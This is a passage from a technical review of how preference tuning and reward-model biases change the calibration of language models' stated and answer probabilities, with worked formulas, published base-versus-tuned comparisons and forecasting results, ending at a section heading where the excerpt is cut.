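Researchers often blame the narrowing on the form of the penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is not symmetrical. The standard objective averages it over the replies of the model in training, so the penalty is large for writing something the base model almost never would, and much smaller for dropping something the base model often wrote. This version is called "mode-seeking" because it supposedly drives a model toward one peak, or mode, of a distribution. The reversed version, which averages over the base model's replies, supposedly preserves all the peaks.

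GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that this intuition often fails for language models. It comes from problems such as fitting a single bell curve to data with two peaks. The curve can't match both peaks, so the direction of the divergence determines whether it sits on one or stretches across both. A language model can give almost any probability to any reply, so it can match a two-peaked target under either version of the penalty. Whether it learns two peaks therefore depends on whether the target, π*, has them.

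For any two replies, the formula gives the answer directly:

log [π*(A)/π*(B)] = log [π₀(A)/π₀(B)] + [r(A) − r(B)]/β.

The base model's preference, the gap in reward and the strength of the penalty (β) together determine how much more likely one reply is than another after training. When the penalty is weak, even a tiny gap in reward makes one reply far more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with β at 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one reply more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another that the base model found equally likely. The model then has, in effect, only one reply, even though training has worked exactly as designed.

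In another of their examples, one good reply has a reward of 0.75 and a second has a reward of 1, but the base model writes the first almost seven times as often. The tuned model still writes the first more often when the penalty β is 0.15, but it switches to the second when β falls below about 0.13. So a developer can change which reply a model writes more often by changing only the penalty.

If two replies earn the same reward, the last term is zero and tuning leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged, whatever the value of β. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the probabilities of even equally good replies diverge during training. The push that training gives a reply equals its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a model gives three answers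 with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the first two earn 1 while the third earns 0. The average reward is 0.8, so both good answers exceed it by 0.2. But the first gets a push of 0.10 and the second only 0.06, so the ratio between their probabilities grows and the more common answer keeps getting the larger push.

GX-Chen and colleagues work out where training with a penalty ends, while Sinha and colleagues work out how a model changes during training on reward alone, and accept that the penalty opposes the drift. A real training run with a weak penalty, stopped before it has settled, could show some of both effects.

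### Familiar replies and majority views

The raters may add to the narrowing. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favor text that is familiar and easy to process, a tendency they call typicality bias. They model the reward as the true usefulness of a reply plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model, since a base model gives high probability to typical text. Putting this reward into the solution gives

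π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true usefulness/β).

If α is above zero, the exponent on the base model's probability is above 1, so the responses the base model was already most likely to write become even more likely in the tuned model.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical reply tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. Their estimate of α was 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.5, the exponent would be about 2.1, and a base model's 70% for A would become 86% even if A and B were equally useful. This calculation is only an illustration, because the estimates come from typicality per token and a particular rating scale,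 and the scores of a reward model used in training may be in quite different units.

Typicality bias, raters' preference for familiar text, is probably the most direct way preference tuning causes substitution, in which a model repeats received opinion instead of assessing the evidence. If most people writing about an election expect the incumbent to win, a base model will usually predict that too. Raters prefer this prediction because it is familiar, and the tuned model then makes it almost every time. This can happen even if the raters know nothing about the election.

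Minority views can disappear even when raters don't have this bias. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case preference collapse. In their first example, 51% of raters prefer one reply and 49% prefer the other. Without a penalty, the model that earns the most reward always gives the majority's reply. A penalty prevents this but carries over the base model's preferences. With β at 1 and a perfect reward model, the trained model's odds are the raters' odds multiplied by the base model's odds. Xiao and colleagues also imagine people who prefer apples to oranges by 70% to 30% and a model that expresses a preference of 90% to 10%. Under the same conditions, this would happen if the base model favored apples 79% of the time.

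If the base model has no preference between two answers, the tuned model's preference depends only on the raters' preference and β. At β = 0.5, a 70% preference among raters becomes 84% in the model. This is the extremizing formula with a factor of 1/β, which here is 2. Tuning with β below 1 therefore extremizes raters' preferences, whether or not the raters hold separate evidence.

Xiao and colleagues had Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, write two replies to each prompt and compared the probabilities the model gave them. One reply often had nearly all of the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is part of the reason, because a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks as the reply gets longer. Stated probabilities are only a few characters long, so length should affect them less.

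Their proposed fix is to change the penalty so that the model's replies match the raters' preferences. This makes sense for questions of taste, such as choosing between apples and oranges, but it would not make a model calibrated. Even if 70% of raters like a forecast that an event will happen, the event may not have a 70% chance of happening.

### Stated numbers are replies too

Suppose a base model, when asked for a probability, writes "90%" with probability 0.5, "70%" with probability 0.3 and "50%" with probability 0.2. Raters like the moderate tone of "70%", so the reward model gives that answer one extra unit of reward. With β at 0.5, the tuned model writes "90%" with probability of about 0.17, "70%" with about 0.76 and "50%" with about 0.07.

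The most common number has dropped from 90% to 70%, but the average has dropped only from 76% to 72%. A researcher who asks each model once will usually see strong hedging, but very little of it will show up in an average of many replies. If the reward model had favored 90% instead, the tuned model would have written it 88% of the time and the average would have risen to 87%. Typicality bias would also make 90% more common in this example, because the base model wrote it most often. With the exponent of 2.1 from above, its share would rise from 50% to 68%.

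Tuning does more damage than the four-point fall suggests, because the same preference applies to every question. On a second question with weaker evidence, for example, the base model might write 90%, 70% and 50% with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Its average is 60%, compared with 76% on the first question. Tuning raises the second question's average to 67% and lowers the first's to 72%, so the gap shrinks from 16 points to less than 6. Most individual replies to either question now give 70%, and this clustering removes much of the forecasts' resolution.

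If the reward ignores the stated number, the solution leaves the numbers that go with each answer unchanged. If a base model chose A 70% of the time and wrote "70% sure" after that answer, the tuned model would choose A 94.5% of the time and still write "70% sure". Its stated probability would be lower than its answer probability, although only the answer probability had changed. A gap between the two therefore doesn't show by itself that tuning taught a model to understate its confidence.

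This case may be common. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes preference tuning as largely about style, and training on checkable answers as a separate, newer stage of post-training. If that stage gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward doesn't depend on the stated number either. It would if developers built the reward from a proper scoring rule. Preference tuning could still affect the stated numbers indirectly, because a model has one set of weights, and a change in tone that raters rewarded in ordinary conversation could carry over to the probabilities it gives.

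### How raters' tastes set the direction

Raters who do look at the number may not score it fairly. Suppose they score a forecast by its squared error but count the error k times when the predicted event doesn't happen, because a confident prediction that fails is embarrassing. If the evidence warrants p and the model states q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + k(1 − p)q²,

and the q that makes it smallest is

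q = p / (p + k(1 − p)).

When k is 1, this is the ordinary Brier score and the best report is p. When k is 3, the best report for an event with a 90% chance is 75%. A model trained on such a reward would learn to say 75% even if it had judged the evidence correctly.

The rule also lowers forecasts that are already below 50%. With k still at 3, an event with a 10% chance gets a forecast of 3.6%. The penalty divides the odds by k, which shifts every forecast of the event down by the same amount in log odds. Platt scaling has a term for this shift, but extremizing does not, so extremizing would correct the forecasts for events with a 90% chance and make those for events with a 10% chance worse.

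To produce hedging on both sides, raters would have to triple the penalty whenever the forecast was on the wrong side of 50%. Then 90% becomes 75% and 10% becomes 25%. But the model can now also say exactly 50%, which is on neither side, so its penalty is always 0.25. This is the best report for every event with a probability between about 12% and 88%. Raters who merely disliked confident mistakes would therefore produce a model that gives 50% for almost everything, at least 72% for the likeliest events, and at most 28% for the least likely.

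Raters can only punish mistakes they can see, though, and they can't see a forecast's mistakes before the event. If they prefer confident forecasts, training raises the stated probabilities. Suppose the scoring otherwise rewards honest reports but adds a bonus of 0.1 times the stated probability. The best report is then p + 0.05, so 80% becomes 85%. If raters reward only confidence, the best report is 100%, and only the penalty for diverging from the base model keeps the stated probability below that.

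### What reward models favor in practice

Tests of actual reward models mostly show that they rate confident answers higher. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took pairs of replies from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and added a line such as "Confidence: 8" to each, on a scale from 0 to 10. When the same reply appeared with a confidence of 7 to 10 and with a confidence of 0 to 3, the reward models consistently rated the high-confidence version higher, both for good replies and for bad ones that raters had rejected. When the good reply had the low confidence and the bad reply the high one, the reward models rated the bad reply higher much more often than they had without the added lines.

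Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally contain no requests for a confidence score. Raters therefore probably never compared a confidence score of 8 with one of 2, and the reward models' general preference for confident language must have carried over to these scores.

They also tested whether this preference affects the language model, by changing the reward model and keeping the rest of the training the same. They tuned Llama 3 8B with a quarter of the single-turn prompts asking for a confidence score. With the ordinary reward model, Llama's expected calibration error on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, was 0.22. When they repeated the tuning with a reward model trained further to favor high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones, the error was 0.12. This is good evidence that the reward helps determine the model's stated confidence, at least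 for one small model on quiz questions.

An earlier study, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), suggests that raters dislike doubt more than they like emphasis. An open reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for answers introduced emphatically, such as with "I'm certain it's", and −1.86 for those introduced with doubt, such as with "I think it's". The human choices used to train such models showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected replies and 4.47% of chosen ones, and emphatic expressions were also slightly more common in rejected replies.

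Plain statements do so well because people trust them. In the same study, participants deciding whether to trust an AI's answer to a hard question about capital cities relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. A model that drops "I think" therefore sounds confident without stating how confident it is.

Newer reward models have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including the top model in one public ranking, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. A capable reward model should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer last. All five models scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When only the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average.

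Developers can reverse such biases in a reward model, sometimes by accident. Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model gave higher scores to long replies. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, penalized long replies so heavily that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A developer who tried to remove overconfidence could also overcorrect and reward too much caution.

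These experiments also concern a model's confidence in its own answer, whereas in a forecast the probability is the answer. A rater who finds "I think the capital is Ngerulmud" weak may find "there is a 97% chance that the government will fall" reckless and prefer 80%. None of these studies tested whether raters do this. The bias against doubt fits the overconfidence that researchers find in quizzes, but it neither gives a reason to expect hedging in forecasts nor rules it out.

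### When raters disagree

Raters often disagree. In two early projects that Korbak and colleagues cite, pairs of raters agreed 68% and 72% of the time. Developers usually fit a single reward model to all the raters' choices anyway. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that if raters compare all pairs of replies equally often, such a model ranks replies by a voting rule called the Borda count. A reply's Borda count is the average chance that a rater prefers it to another reply when comparing the two.

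This rule can favor the reply that the fewest people dislike. Suppose raters judge three answers to a political question: a confident yes, a confident no and "it could go either way". Forty percent rank the confident yes first and the confident no last. Another 40% rank them in the opposite order. The remaining 20% rank the middle answer first and split evenly on the other two.

Raters prefer the middle answer to each confident answer in 60% of comparisons, so its Borda count is 60%. They prefer each confident answer to the other confident answer in 50% of comparisons and to the middle answer in 40%, for a count of 45%. The middle answer therefore wins, although only a fifth of raters like it best. Tuning magnifies its lead. If the base model wrote all three answers equally often, the tuned model would write the middle one 53% of the time at β = 0.5 and 97% of the time at β = 0.1. A forecasting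 model that learned from these raters would appear to hedge, but its answers would actually be a compromise between two groups of confident people.

With a different set of raters and replies, the middle answer can lose. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains, the Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other option head to head. Suppose the replies are a moderate forecast, a bold forecast and a badly written version of the bold forecast. Fifty-one percent of raters rank them in that order. The other 49% rank the well-written bold forecast first, the badly written one second and the moderate one last. The moderate forecast beats each of the others 51% of the time, so its Borda count is 51%. The well-written bold forecast beats the moderate one 49% of the time and the badly written one every time, so its count is about 75%. It wins only because the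 badly written version was included in the comparisons.

The Borda count also doesn't reflect how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, but the information is vital to a minority. Because comparisons record only which reply someone preferred, the majority's mild preference wins. They prove that no method that uses only such comparisons can always identify the reply that does the most good on average. Forecasts could suffer in the same way. Most readers care little whether a risk is 90% or 99%, but their slight dislike of a number that sounds extreme could outweigh the needs of an insurer, for whom the difference is between a 10% and a 1% chance of avoiding a loss.

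Theory therefore predicts that a tuned model's stated probabilities will concentrate, but not around which number. The number it states most often might be 50%, 70% or 95%, depending on what its base model tended to write, what its raters liked and which replies they happened to compare. The concentration is also only a tendency. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained on example replies can give replies that are too varied or too uniform, depending on the model and the dataset.

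## Controlled comparisons of base and tuned versions of the same model

Theory leaves the direction of the effect open, so the natural test is to ask a model the same questions before and after tuning. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic made this comparison briefly in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), but they mostly studied base models of up to 52 billion parameters. They asked multiple-choice questions with lettered options and recorded the probability the model gave each letter. Their largest model was well calibrated on several large question sets, including MMLU, a widely used test covering 57 subjects.

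This good calibration depended on the format. A model that writes out its answer divides its probability between "Washington", "George Washington" and other ways of saying the same thing, whereas the letter of a multiple-choice option is a single token. Calibration also got worse when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", which even the largest model chose too rarely.

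In a quick extra experiment, Kadavath and colleagues drew the same calibration curves for models they had tuned with RLHF. These models looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three different tests. This adjustment raises each option's probability to the power 1/2.5, or 0.4, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With two options, it is the extremizing formula with a factor of 0.4, and it turns 97% into 80%. The tuned models' answer probabilities therefore needed to move toward the middle, whereas a hedging model would need the opposite correction.

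A single temperature worked, which fits the theory of typicality bias. If tuning raises the base model's probabilities to the power 2.5, a temperature of 2.5 exactly undoes the change. But Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive tuning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot fix.

The comparison became widely known a year later through OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes plots of GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU before and after post-training. OpenAI describes the base model as highly calibrated and writes that post-training hurt its calibration significantly. Both versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice questions in the exams OpenAI used, so a loss of knowledge probably does not explain the change. Developers' recent reports omit calibration, so most newer evidence comes from open models.

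### Why choosing the best answer looks like overconfidence

Both sets of plots show the probabilities the models assigned to answers, rather than how confident the models said they were. This matters because a sensible way of answering questions produces a plot that shows poor calibration.

If the evidence on a question gives A a 70% chance of being right and B, C and D 10% each, a student who knows this will mark A every time, despite their doubt. A base model that samples its answers will choose B, C or D about three times in ten, because it learned to reproduce the range of things that might come next. It is right on 52% of such questions (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²), compared with 70% for a tuned model that always picks A.

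The tuned model looks much worse than the base model on a calibration plot, because it gives 100% to options that are right 70% of the time and 0% to options that are right 10% of the time. But these probabilities now describe the model's decision about what to write. If someone asked it how likely option A was, it might still write "70%".

Kadavath and colleagues were able to correct their tuned models by adjusting the temperature, so the answer probabilities must still have reflected some of the models' uncertainty, on a distorted scale. If tuning had pushed a probability from 70% all the way to 100%, no temperature could have restored it, because 1 raised to any power is still 1.

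### Six open models before and after tuning

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked whether the training or the chat format was responsible. Tuned models normally receive questions inside a chat template, which labels text as coming from the user or the assistant. Earlier studies had tested tuned models only with this template, so they could not separate its effect from the effect of training.

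Researchers tested six open models from Meta, Alibaba and Google on MMLU under three conditions: the base model with a plain prompt, the tuned model with the same prompt, and the tuned model with the chat template.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned (chat) | ECE, base | ECE, tuned (plain) | ECE, tuned (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
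| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Tuning made all six models more accurate but worse calibrated. On average, ECE rose by 0.13 with the plain prompt and by another 0.03 with the chat template, so most of the increase came from the training. The Brier score also got worse for every model, despite the gains in accuracy. Within each family, the larger model had the lower ECE after tuning.

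ECE has no sign, but in the worst case the direction is clear. The tuned Gemma 3 4B picked the right answer 58% of the time in the chat format, and its ECE was 0.42. A model that gave 100% to every answer it picked would get the same figure. (This assumes that the ECE covers only the chosen answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they scored all four options, but a model with 58% accuracy could not then have a Brier score as high as the 0.42 they report for it.)

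### Asking for the confidence directly

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then measured confidence in three ways. They recorded the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether an answer was correct, asked it for a percentage, and asked it for one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers. They asked about each of the four options in turn rather than letting the model choose an answer.

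The average ECE across the six models was:

| Version | True or false | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Tuned, plain prompt | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Tuned, chat, option shown as the model's answer | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Tuned, chat, option shown as the user's answer | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.24 |

When stating confidence as a percentage, the tuned model in its normal chat setting did worse than its base model in all six pairs. Few comparisons of stated probabilities before and after tuning exist, and this one does not suggest that tuning makes models understate their confidence. But the base models did badly too. Since one option in four is correct, writing "25%" every time would give an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.19. Among the base models, only Llama 3.1 70B beat that Brier score with its percentages.

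The design also makes it hard to tell some kinds of hedging from overconfidence. Most options are wrong, so raising their probabilities toward 50% looks like too much confidence. For example, a model's evidence might support 91% for one of four options and 3% for each of the others. If the model reports 70% and 22% instead, its probabilities add up to 136%. If it reports 50% for every option, they add up to 200%, and its ECE is 0.25.

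Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues added up the model's confidence in each of the four options. When they showed the options as the model's own answers, the average totals ran from about 198% to 315%, depending on the method. Hedging could produce the lowest total but not the highest, which averages 79% per option. A model that gives 79% to each of four mutually exclusive answers rates nearly any answer it is shown as probably correct. The equivalent fault in forecasting would be to give 79% both to an event happening and to it not happening. A shift term could partly correct that, but neither extremizing nor its reverse would.

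### Whose answer it is

The last two rows of the table come from the experiment that gave the study its title. The question and proposed answer were the same in both conditions, but the answer appeared in the assistant's turn in one, as if the model had written it, and in the user's message in the other. Average confidence was higher when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn, by 16 points with the true-or-false method, 18 with percentages and 27 with phrases.

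The direction is surprising because tuned models often agree too readily with their users, which would raise confidence in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats an answer as likely to be right because it appears to have chosen that answer itself. The effect also appeared in maths word problems, questions about common misconceptions and a version of MMLU without answer options. In GPT-5.2, a proprietary OpenAI model, the gaps were 8, 11 and 22 points.

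Besides changing whose answer it was, the two prompts differed slightly in wording. One asked how confident the model was that "your answer" was correct, and the other asked about "the answer". The prompt with the user's answer also began by introducing a question "with answer", which may have made it look more like a text to check. Developers can still present the model's answer as the user's, whatever the reason it works. Doing so brought the ECE for phrases below the base models' average, though the ECE for percentages remained slightly above it.

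This effect may not occur in direct forecasts. A model asked for the probability that a government will fall has not yet given an answer. The effect could return if the model first concludes "yes" and then states a probability, because its own turn would already contain that conclusion.

### The case for stated probabilities

These results seem to conflict with an earlier, much-cited finding. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 70B Chat on trivia, science questions and common misconceptions. They estimated answer probabilities by asking each question ten times and counting how often the most common answer came up. They also asked the models for a best guess and the probability that it was correct.

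The stated probabilities were usually better calibrated than the answer probabilities. For GPT-4 on trivia, calibration error was 0.024 for stated probabilities and 0.078 for answer probabilities. Asking for several guesses, each with its own probability, often helped further. ChatGPT's error on science questions was 0.234 when it gave one guess and 0.065 when it gave four. Thinking of alternatives leaves less probability for the first answer, and psychologists have found that it reduces overconfidence in people too.

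There were exceptions. Claude 1's stated probabilities had a higher error than its answer probabilities on two of the three tests. Llama 2 70B Chat's stated probabilities had a lower error on all three, but separated right answers from wrong ones less well on trivia.

Both studies can be right because they made different comparisons. Tian and colleagues compared stated probabilities with answer probabilities in the same tuned model. They did not ask any base model to state a probability, so their result cannot show whether tuning made stated probabilities better or worse. Their only comparison with a base model used answer probabilities, which tuning generally made worse for Llama 2 70B, as it had for GPT-4.

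The choice of which answers to score makes an even larger difference. Tian and colleagues scored only the model's best guess, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored all four options. For example, a hypothetical model might be right 80% of the time with its best guess and write "85%" for that guess, but write "80%" for any of the other options if asked. Its ECE would be 0.05 if only best guesses were scored and 0.56 if all four options were.

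The two studies also obtained the numbers differently. Tian and colleagues used what the model wrote. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored every possible percentage, subtracted how strongly the model favored it when given no question, and chose the percentage with the highest adjusted score. This corrects for the model's bias toward certain numbers, but users would not see the result. Tian and colleagues describe their calibration error as an average of squared gaps, so its size cannot be compared with the ECE in the tables above.

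This finding fits the theoretical case in which tuning raises the probability a model assigns to its answer but not the confidence it states. In these tests, the stated confidence was usually closer to the model's actual accuracy.

### Rewording the question

Adjusting the temperature can fix probabilities that are too extreme, but it can't restore lost information about which answers are doubtful. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested for such a loss in *Mapping from Meaning*, using the base and chat versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 1,000 questions from each of two quiz datasets. They took 12 answers to each question, measured how much the answers differed in meaning, and checked whether they differed more on questions that the model got wrong. Their score is the area under the curve, where 50 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect.

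Cox and colleagues first used one wording per question. The base model scored 87.5 on trivia and 77.8 on a dataset of real search queries, while the chat model scored 79.2 and 68.1. When they spread the 12 answers over six paraphrases of each question, the base model hardly changed, but the chat model rose to 83.6 and 73.1, which closed about half of the gap.

The chat model was evidently more sensitive to wording than the base model. It tended to repeat an answer when the wording stayed the same, and was more likely to change it when the question was rephrased. Someone who asks a question 12 times in the same words will therefore see more agreement than the model's knowledge justifies. This reduces resolution as well as calibration. A simple precaution for forecasting systems that run a model several times would be to reword the question between runs.

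### When tuning lowered the error

Contrary to the usual result, *Resisting Correction* (Cataneo, 2026) reported that the tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B was better calibrated than the base version. On 500 maths word problems, the ECE was 0.65 for the base model and 0.28 for the tuned one.

The simplest explanation is that the tuned model may have solved more problems, though Cataneo reports no accuracy for either model. If both models typically stated 80% confidence, and the base model was right 15% of the time and the tuned one 52%, their errors would be exactly 0.65 and 0.28. Tuning would then have improved the maths without changing the stated confidence. In the MMLU comparison, accuracy rose by less than 9 points in every pair, so it could have had much less effect on the errors.

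Cataneo's experiment tested whether models accept corrections, so after each answer the prompt supplied an outside confidence figure, such as 25% or 95%, before asking for the model's own confidence. Under direct instructions, both versions mostly repeated the supplied figure. An ECE calculated from such replies therefore partly measures how well the supplied figures matched the model's success rate.

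Small base models may also not understand the request. When the prompt told the models to choose the lower of two values and the supplied figure was about 27%, the base model's average reply was 90%. The tuned model, given a figure of 25%, replied 25%. A base model that can't follow a question about confidence will have a high ECE regardless of what it knows, and tuning will lower the error by teaching it to follow instructions. I expect this problem to shrink in larger models and in prompts that include worked examples.

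### Questions whose answers are uncertain

A model that knew everything could answer every quiz question with 100% confidence, but even someone who had read everything would often have to put a forecast at 60%. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, used US census data to set a task closer to forecasting. They gave models ten facts about a person, such as age, and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. People with the same ten facts earn different amounts, so the right answer is usually a probability well below 100%.

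One study compared eight pairs of base and tuned models using data about 160,000 people, and measured average confidence minus accuracy. With multiple-choice answers, the base models tended to be underconfident and the tuned ones overconfident. Llama 3 70B was right about 70% of the time in both versions, but its average confidence rose from about 63% to 91% after tuning.

The base models, which had not been tuned, appeared to hedge, with answer probabilities bunched around 50%. Part of this may come from the method, because Cruz and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results. A model that leans toward "A", whichever answer it labels, might give "above $50,000" 90% in one order and 30% in the other, for an average of 60%. But Kadavath and colleagues also found probabilities typically close to 50% when they asked base models, without giving examples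 first, whether the models' own answers were true.

The tuned version of Mixtral 8x7B was also overconfident when it had little evidence. Cruz and colleagues gave the base and tuned versions two facts about each person, then four, then six, and so on. Both were less confident when they had fewer facts, as they should be. But the tuned version's answers were still far closer to 0% or 100% than the base model's, even when the facts supported little more than a guess.

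When Cruz and colleagues instead asked for the probability as a number, the tuned models' average bias was roughly neutral, while the base models tended to be overconfident. Tuning lowered expected calibration error (ECE) in four of the eight pairs and raised it in the other four, and the average was about 0.21 both before and after tuning. Cruz and colleagues conclude from all five of their prediction tasks that tuning generally improves the calibration of stated probabilities.

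This is probably the most relevant comparison for the hedging claim, since it uses stated probabilities for outcomes that are truly uncertain. Compression should have made the tuned models underconfident, but on average it didn't. However, the average bias can be near zero even when the probabilities are too high for some people and too low for others. The measure also doesn't separate overconfidence from probabilities that are too high or too low overall. The base version of Llama 3 70B had the second fault. It ranked people by income quite well but was right only 54% of the time, less than the 63% it would have scored by always answering "below $50,000", and the measure recorded this as overconfidence.

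The models also could not reason before answering. Cruz and colleagues began each reply with "0." and took the two most likely digits, whereas forecasting systems usually let a model write out its arguments first. In the o3 examples, the hedging happened while the model was reasoning.

### Comparisons on future events

Very few studies compare base and tuned models on real forecasting questions. In *Introducing FORECAST*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) did so for two generations of OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. They tried asking for stated probabilities, but most models gave too few usable numbers or inconsistent ones, so they used token probabilities instead.

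The tuned versions scored better than the base versions. On 188 questions, the first OLMo's accuracy rose from 21% to 65% and its Brier score improved from 0.82 to 0.38. On 145 questions, OLMo 2's accuracy rose from 51% to 59% and its Brier score improved from 0.44 to 0.41. However, all four Brier scores are close to the share of questions the model got wrong, as they would be for a forecaster who is always nearly certain. The improvement therefore seems to come from more right answers, with little sign of better-judged confidence. The first OLMo's base version scored far below chance on yes-or-no questions, so tuning may have helped mostly by stopping it from giving the same wrong answer by default.

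The scoring could not have detected hedging properly anyway. Yuan and colleagues say they compared the model's confidence with a target based on the Metaculus crowd's forecast, not with the outcome. Their formula sets the target at 73% even when the crowd was certain and right, so a model that gave a justified 97% would lose points.

Other forecasting papers use the word "base" differently. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), it means Phi-4 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 before extra training on forecasting questions. Both models had already been post-trained, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of that post-training.

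### What the comparisons can settle

There is strong evidence from several developers' models that tuning makes answer probabilities more extreme, for census incomes as well as quiz questions. The hedging claim would be wrong if it were about answer probabilities. There is less evidence on stated probabilities and it is mixed, but none of these studies found that tuning moves stated probabilities toward 50%.

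It is less clear which part of the training is responsible. Kadavath and colleagues studied RLHF specifically, but most of the other studies compare a base model with its developer's released version, which has been through instruction tuning, preference tuning and sometimes training on checkable answers. One plausible cause is that reward models score confident replies higher, and another is that training rewards right answers regardless of the stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues, who mainly blamed instruction tuning and machine-written training data in a 2023 analysis.

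Most of the models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026, and developers of the strongest models rarely release a base version. For example, Cruz and colleagues could test only the tuned version of GPT-4o mini, whose stated probabilities were among the best calibrated they found.

A model can be overconfident on quizzes and still hedge in forecasts, because the same stated probability can be too high for a hard quiz question and too low for a well-supported forecast. To test whether tuning causes hedging, researchers would need to ask the base and tuned versions for probabilities on the same future events and compare their calibration slopes. The prompt would need enough examples for the base model to understand the task.

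## Track records: what tuned models say about future events

Even without a base model for comparison, a tuned model's forecasts can show whether there is any hedging to explain.

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is an early report of hedging by a forecasting system, built at the University of California, Berkeley. The system searched for news, had two versions of GPT-4 reason about each question, and combined six of their forecasts into one. On 914 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting sites, its Brier score was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the sites' crowds.

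On a separate set of questions used for development, the system beat the crowd when the crowd was unsure (forecasts between 30% and 70%) but did worse than the crowd when the crowd was nearly certain. The system rarely gave low probabilities. Halawi and colleagues suggested that safety training, the part of post-training that discourages harmful answers, had made the model hedge. Alur and colleagues later made a similar claim about RLHF.

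The system's calibration curve gives this some support. Events it put near 0% happened less often than it predicted, and events it put near 100% happened more often. Its score also improved more slowly than the crowd's as questions neared their end, when the evidence should have been more decisive. Halawi and colleagues also report that on questions where the crowd was within 5 points of 0% or 100%, the system's accuracy was 7% higher but its Brier score was 0.04 worse. If they are comparing it with the crowd, this result is hard to interpret, because a well-calibrated crowd would be right on at least 95% of such questions, which leaves no room for a 7% gain.

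The system's design could also have made it cautious. It dropped the extremes from its six forecasts and averaged the rest, which tends to pull forecasts toward 50%. Three of the six came from a version of GPT-4 that Halawi and colleagues had trained on forecasts within 15 points of the crowd's. They had averaged each of these with the crowd's forecast before training. The plain models, without the added news and better prompts, had also been through safety training, yet Halawi and colleagues list overconfidence among the models' faults. The remaining hedging was mild, since standard recalibration methods did not improve the system's score.

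In an online discussion of the paper, one of its authors said that the models avoid values below about 5% even when the evidence supports them, but that this need not hurt calibration. For example, a model might assign 10% both to events with a 2% chance and to equally many events with an 18% chance. Events it puts at 10% then happen 10% of the time, so its calibration curve looks perfect, but the loss of resolution raises its Brier score by 0.0064 per question.

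A reader in the same discussion suggested that some apparent hedging is actually poor reasoning. For example, a model might be forecasting whether something will happen by November 30 when it has news from that day showing that it hasn't. If the model fails to infer that time has run out, it may still give a middling forecast, even if it has no tendency to avoid extreme probabilities.

### Bots and professionals

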